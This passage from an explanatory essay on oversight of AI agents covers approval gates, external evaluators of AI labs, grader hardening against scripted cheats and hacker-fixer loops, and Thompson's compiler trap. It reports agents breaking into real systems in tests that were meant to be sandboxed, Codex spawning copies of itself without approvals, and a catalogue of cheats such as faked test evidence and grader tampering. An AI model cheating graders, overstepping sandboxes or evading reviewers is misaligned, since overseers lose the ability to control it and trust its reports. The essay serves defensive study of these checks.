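Caper's approvals took a median of 3.2 seconds, which is tolerable for one command but adds up over hundreds. Human approval can keep the agent waiting for hours. Trębacz and colleagues report that automatic review made Codex stop for human approval about 200 times less often.

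Strict restrictions also prevent legitimate work. In *Permission Denied*, Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026) ran 12 coding agents on 89 tasks under limits on network access, file changes and administrator rights. Success rates fell by 7.1 to 18.3 percentage points, and costs rose by 16% to 167%. Seven tasks became impossible because they required something the policy forbade. The agents saw only unexplained errors when a restriction blocked them. A gate that gives its reasons may interfere less with legitimate work, since Codex finds an acceptable alternative more than half the time after a refusal.

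Users bypass gates they find too annoying, which is why Saltzer and Schroeder wanted protection to be easy to use. Anthropic found that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission prompts turned off. Nearly half of active command-line users had written rules that let the agent run almost any command without asking. Auto mode ignores such broad rules while it is on. At OpenAI, Trębacz and colleagues found a configuration file that always allowed Codex to start another copy of itself with approvals disabled.

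An automatic reviewer that people leave on may therefore protect them better than prompts they ignore. But Anthropic still recommends that users personally review the agent's actions when it makes high-stakes changes to live systems. A company could use automatic review for routine commands so that its staff can focus on reviewing the release.

### Harm in permitted steps

A gate that judges one action at a time can miss harm that builds up. If an agent may issue refunds of up to $100 without approval, it can pay out $18,000 in 200 refunds of $90. A limit on the daily total would stop this, but only if someone thought to set one beforehand. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could split harm across commands that each look benign, or delay it until after Caper's trial run, but they tested neither case.

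Agents can also misuse a service they are allowed to contact, as OpenAI's agents did with the package service before the attack on Hugging Face. A gate that checked only whether they were allowed to contact the service would not have stopped them. Claude Code's reviewer now checks whether code is being uploaded to a public or a private destination, which helps with one form of misuse.

Codex's reviewer checks only requests to leave the sandbox, so it can't stop harm done inside the sandbox. Trębacz and colleagues warn that the reviewer isn't a defence against a scheming model, which could make a harmful request look ordinary.

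## Who controls the checker, and how a check is itself tested

Even if an agent can't reach a check, the company that builds or sells the agent often can. It may choose the auditor, pay the auditor's fee or write the test, and it usually stands to make money if the agent passes. Some of the best evidence on how much this matters comes from studies of pollution.

### Pollution auditors and air monitors

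In the Indian state of Gujarat, many polluting plants had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, so an auditor who reported violations risked losing a customer. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year trial with the regulator on 473 plants. About half of them, chosen at random, moved to a system with four changes:

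1. The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random.
2. A central fund paid every auditor a fixed fee.
3. A separate technical team repeated a random sample of the measurements.
4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for particulates, when the true figure was 59%. Many of the false readings fell just below the limit. Auditors under the new system were about 80% less likely to falsely report a reading above the limit as compliant. The plants responded by polluting less, and the worst polluters cut their emissions most.

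Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new one, so a few dishonest firms can't explain the old results. The trial doesn't show which of the four changes mattered most, because the plants received all four together.

In China, local governments ran the air monitors and also had pollution targets to meet. The central government then installed automatic monitors that sent their readings straight to it. *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (Greenstone, He, Jia and Liu, 2022) made 654 separate comparisons of readings from just before and just after the switch. Reported concentrations of coarse particles rose by 35% at once and stayed higher. Satellite data showed no matching jump, so the air had not suddenly become dirtier.

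Automation took the reporting away from local officials, but they could still reach the sensors. In 2016, officials in the city of Xi'an made the air look cleaner by stuffing cotton gauze into the air intakes of monitoring equipment, much as someone might fake a camera's view by sticking a picture over the lens.

### AI developers as their own assessors

AI developers are in a similar position to the plants when they assess the risks of their own models. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing aims of their own. According to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, the report runs to 186 pages and also covers automated research and chemical and biological weapons.

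In October, the evaluation group METR published an outside review by Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They agreed, as a best guess, that the risk was low, but attributed this mainly to the models' limited abilities and much less to safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one.

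Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. They could judge whether its argument was coherent, but not whether Anthropic had accurately described the logs, tests and training runs behind it. Examples that appeared only in the internal version led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

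Two later reviews drew on much more evidence. Anthropic supplied extensive internal data for METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold. In the companion study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the reviewers had found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers.

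METR was free to publish its main conclusions and to say that redactions had removed important evidence. Readers therefore know that evidence is missing, but they can't use it to recheck the conclusions. The reviewers learned more from their greater access, but it also made their findings harder for others to verify.

### Evaluators inside the laboratory

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that every leading AI company give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. The evaluators would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess how it trains its models. Amodei compared them to the government supervisors who sometimes work inside banks.

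Anthropic began the following month with a team from METR. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, reports that the team has six members and that the company cannot veto what they publish. Anthropic can still require redactions of some sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that evaluators should own no shares in the firm they evaluate and should not depend on it financially or operationally.

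An episode from that summer shows how outsiders can help before they write anything. Claude models had broken into other organisations' real systems during cybersecurity tests. Their instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a faulty set-up had left them connected. Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts and announced three such incidents in July. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the search had missed a batch of transcripts, which contained a fourth incident. Staff found the batch in August while collecting material for METR.

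Critics doubt that the arrangement amounts to oversight. SE Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, written a month before the METR team's access was announced, makes four main objections:

- METR itself has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies.
- It has about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands.
- It refuses cash from AI companies but accepts free use of their models, which is worth a great deal of money.
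- A bank can't dismiss its government supervisor, but Anthropic can withdraw METR's access.

The last is the hardest to answer, and better staffing wouldn't fix it. METR has published findings unfavorable to Anthropic, though. An earlier review, METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, found that the company's February report did not adequately support its conclusion. But none of these reviews stopped Anthropic from doing anything it wanted to do, so they don't show how the relationship would hold up if one did. In *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR also stated that it had not meant to claim that it had audited anything or was providing meaningful oversight.

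The arrangement goes about halfway toward the Gujarat reforms. METR takes no fee from Anthropic, but Anthropic chose METR, and no second team repeats a random sample of its work. A government or industry fund could assign and pay evaluators, and have another group redo some of their reviews. That would also require repeatable tests. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, told TechCrunch that repeatable tests and expertise matter as well as access, EconoTimes reports.

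### Honest work must pass and known cheats must fail

An independent examiner can still use a bad test. The basic way to check a test is to run it on work whose quality is already known. For the date function, a developer could submit two correct versions written in different ways, which must both pass, and three bad versions, which must all fail: one that recognises only the twelve published dates, one that crashes the scorer and one that does nothing.

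Ghosh releases a task from the signed environments described earlier only when every honest solution scores 1 and every scripted cheat scores 0. The two underlying tasks have four honest solutions and 40 cheats between them.

| Kind of cheat | Number |
|---|---|
| False report, or a report with no test run behind it | 8 |
| Faked test evidence | 6 |
| Changing or looking into what the grader reads | 6 |
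| Opening or using something off limits | 5 |
| Moving a secret to a forbidden place | 5 |
| Report that hedges or makes no claim | 4 |
| Plausible but wrong work | 4 |
| Looking for the answer elsewhere | 2 |

Most of the cheating scripts do the whole job honestly and then add a single violation, so if one scores 0, the violation must be the reason. A 0 would prove little if the script also did poor work, because the grader might have rejected it for that instead.

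The two honest solutions to each task use different methods, so that the grader can't be fitted to one way of working. This matters because the grader also scored some honest work 0 in the trial runs. Ghosh fixed these cases and kept them as tests.

The gate covers only cheats that somebody has thought of. In one version, a script that wrote a secret backwards into a file got full marks, and a hostile review in November found a kind of special-casing that the grader had missed. Each hole led to another scripted cheat and a new version of the task. One hole is still open. A correct program that special-cases a particular pair of version numbers can truthfully report a pass and score 1. Claude Opus 5.5 took no rewarded shortcuts in 127 runs on eight hardened tasks, but Ghosh points out that a model trained against the graders might find some.

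### Attack-and-repair loops

People run out of ideas for cheats, so researchers have begun to automate the search. In BenchJack's repeated patching and the hacker-fixer method, both described earlier, one AI agent attacks the verifier and another repairs it.

The repairing agent could stop exploits simply by making the verifier reject nearly everything, so *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* accepts a repair only if honest work still passes. On KernelBench, the graphics-chip benchmark, the researchers used only one reference solution for this test to save money. The repairs blocked a legitimate way of loading custom code along with the real exploits. This problem went undetected because the reference solution didn't load code that way.

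Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, built a more careful version. They first move the verifier into its own sandbox and copy in only the files it needs. The attacker may read the verifier's code but can't change it. Each repair then has to get through three tests:

1. A reviewer rejects it if it weakens a real check or changes what counts as finishing the task.
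2. All the stored honest solutions that can be replayed must still pass.
3. A fresh agent, which has seen neither the verifier nor a solution, must be able to do the task and pass.

The third guards against repairs that happen to suit the stored solutions but leave a newcomer no way to succeed.

The attacker and repairer ran on GPT-5.6 Luna, a weaker model, because developers have to prepare tests now for future agents. Zeng and colleagues then let stronger models attack 102 Terminal Bench tasks. The table shows the share of Claude Opus 5's attempts that succeeded.

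| Type of attempt | Original | Verifier moved | After repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest work | 93.1% | 94.4% | 91.2% |
| Attack without hints | 69.9% | 30.1% | 12.1% |
| Attack guided by published exploits | 95.4% | 18.3% | 5.2% |
| Attack after reading the verifier's code | 99.3% | 96.1% | 63.1% |

Moving the verifier provided most of the protection against published exploits, but hardly hindered an attacker who could read the code. The repairs helped more against that attacker, who still succeeded 63.1% of the time. Much of the apparent safety in the second row therefore depends on the agent not knowing how the verifier works. Developers should not count on that ignorance lasting if the code is public, or if training gives the agent thousands of chances to learn what passes.

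Repeating the loop worked better than collecting a batch of attacks and repairing everything at once. With the three tests in force, a single repair left the code-reading attacks succeeding 83.3% of the time. Without the tests, that rate fell to 72.5%, but honest success also fell, to 83.0%, so anyone who measured only the attacks would have preferred the worse repair.

The results probably overstate the method's effectiveness somewhat, because all 102 tasks were ones that Luna could solve and that had honest solutions to replay. The loop also has parts that nobody checks in the same way. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol decided which successful attacks, including its own, were really cheating.

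Such judgements can change the results greatly. Zeng and colleagues report that 47 of the 89 tasks in Terminal Bench 2.0 are exploitable, while an overlapping team reported only 13 in the earlier hacker-fixer paper. Both papers report 3,632 cheating runs in their full audits.

### Thompson's compiler

An examiner can test the verifier with known cheats, but then has to trust the list of cheats, the judge who labelled them and the software that ran the test. Checking those takes more software and more judges. In his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Ken Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system, showed how far this need for trust extends.

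Programmers write source code, which people can read, and a program called a compiler turns it into machine code, which the computer runs. The compiler is itself a program, and an older copy of the compiler usually compiles it. Thompson described an attack that uses this loop:

1. Change the compiler's source so that, whenever it compiles the program that handles logins, it adds a secret password.
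2. Add a second change, so that whenever the compiler compiles a compiler, it inserts both changes into the result.
3. Compile this source, install the new compiler, and put the original, clean source back.

From then on, the source code of the login program and the compiler is clean, so reading it would reveal nothing. But every new compiler built with the installed one carries both changes and adds the secret password to every login program it compiles. Thompson concluded that you can't trust code you did not write entirely yourself. He added that the trick would work equally well in other programs that handle programs, and even in hardware.

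In the 2000s, David A. Wheeler worked out a practical reply called diverse double-compiling. Suppose we suspect compiler A, and we have its source code and an unrelated compiler T.

1. Compile A's source with T. This gives a compiler, B, whose machine code looks different from A's because T produced it.
2. Compile A's source again, this time with B, to get C.
3. Compare C with A, byte for byte.

If A matches its source code, A and B implement the same program and must produce the same output from the same input. Compiling that source with A produces A, so compiling it with B must produce an identical compiler, C. If A contains Thompson's trap, C will lack it and the comparison will fail. Wheeler used the method on several real compilers, including the widely used GCC, and it exposed a deliberately trapped Lisp compiler.

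Compiler T can be imperfect as long as it has no trap that matches the one in A, and an attacker would find it hard to plant matching traps in two compilers with different histories. The regress remains, since somebody still has to read A's source, and the comparison program and the computers could be corrupt. But a successful attack now needs several unrelated things to fail in the same way.

### When AI writes the checks

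AI systems now write most of the code at the leading laboratories, including code for the graders, monitors and training environments that shape the next model. That model then writes more of the same code. A fault can survive in this loop much as Thompson's trap does. If a grader overlooks some kind of poor work, training with that grader may produce a model that does more of that work and is less likely to notice the gap when it revises the grader. This can happen without anyone planning it. Although anyone can read the source code, it is increasingly reviewed by another copy of the model that wrote it.

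Wheeler's reply works for part of this problem. A laboratory can compile its code twice. It can also have two unrelated models write graders from the same specification, run both graders on the same submissions, and send every disagreement to a person. But comparing two training runs doesn't reveal tampering with a model, because honest runs with different equipment or random seeds also produce different models.

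Developers already use their models to check their models. In a section of Anthropic's *Risk Report*, Claude reviews the company's assessment of the danger from Claude models. After the fourth cybersecurity incident, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged. The scan found nothing else as serious as the four known incidents. No human team could read 9.2 million transcripts, so the alternative to review by AI is often no review.

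The scan did find the four known incidents again, which is a small test of the "known cheats must fail" kind. But a scan that independently catches each incident with probability 0.47 would still find all four about 5% of the time, so this result can't rule out a scan that misses half of all incidents. All four also came from tests by the same outside partner, so the scan may have been better at finding incidents of that type than others.

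### Two checks with the same weakness

Adding a second check helps only as far as it makes different mistakes. Suppose 100 submissions are bad and each of two checks misses 10 of them. If the misses are independent, both checks miss

0.10 × 0.10 = 1%.

Suppose 8 of each check's 10 misses come from a weakness that both share, such as passing work because its summary sounds confident. Those 8 submissions get past both checks, so the pair misses at least 8%. Adding a third check with the same weakness would leave the miss rate at about 8%.

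A less accurate check can be the more useful one to add if it misses different submissions. If an AI judge misses 10% of bad submissions and a second check misses 30% for unrelated reasons, the share that both miss is 0.10 × 0.30 = 3%. This is an argument for pairing an AI judge with a crude program or a hurried human reader rather than with a second AI judge that scores slightly better.

People often make the same mistakes even when they work separately. In an experiment that John Knight and Nancy Leveson published in 1986, students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program from the same specification. The versions were individually reliable over a million tests, but two or more of them failed on the same test far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Two AI models that learned from much the same text may well make the same mistakes more often than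 those students did. Among the Lean proof checkers described earlier, the one that had copied part of Lean's kernel also had the kernel's bug.

A developer can plant known cheats to measure how often two checks miss the same ones. If each check misses 20 out of 200 and the misses are independent, both checks should miss about two of the same cheats, so 16 shared misses would reveal a shared weakness. The measurement covers only the kinds of cheat that the developer planted. It also goes out of date if the developer trains the agent against both checks, because the only cheats that training still rewards are those that both checks miss.
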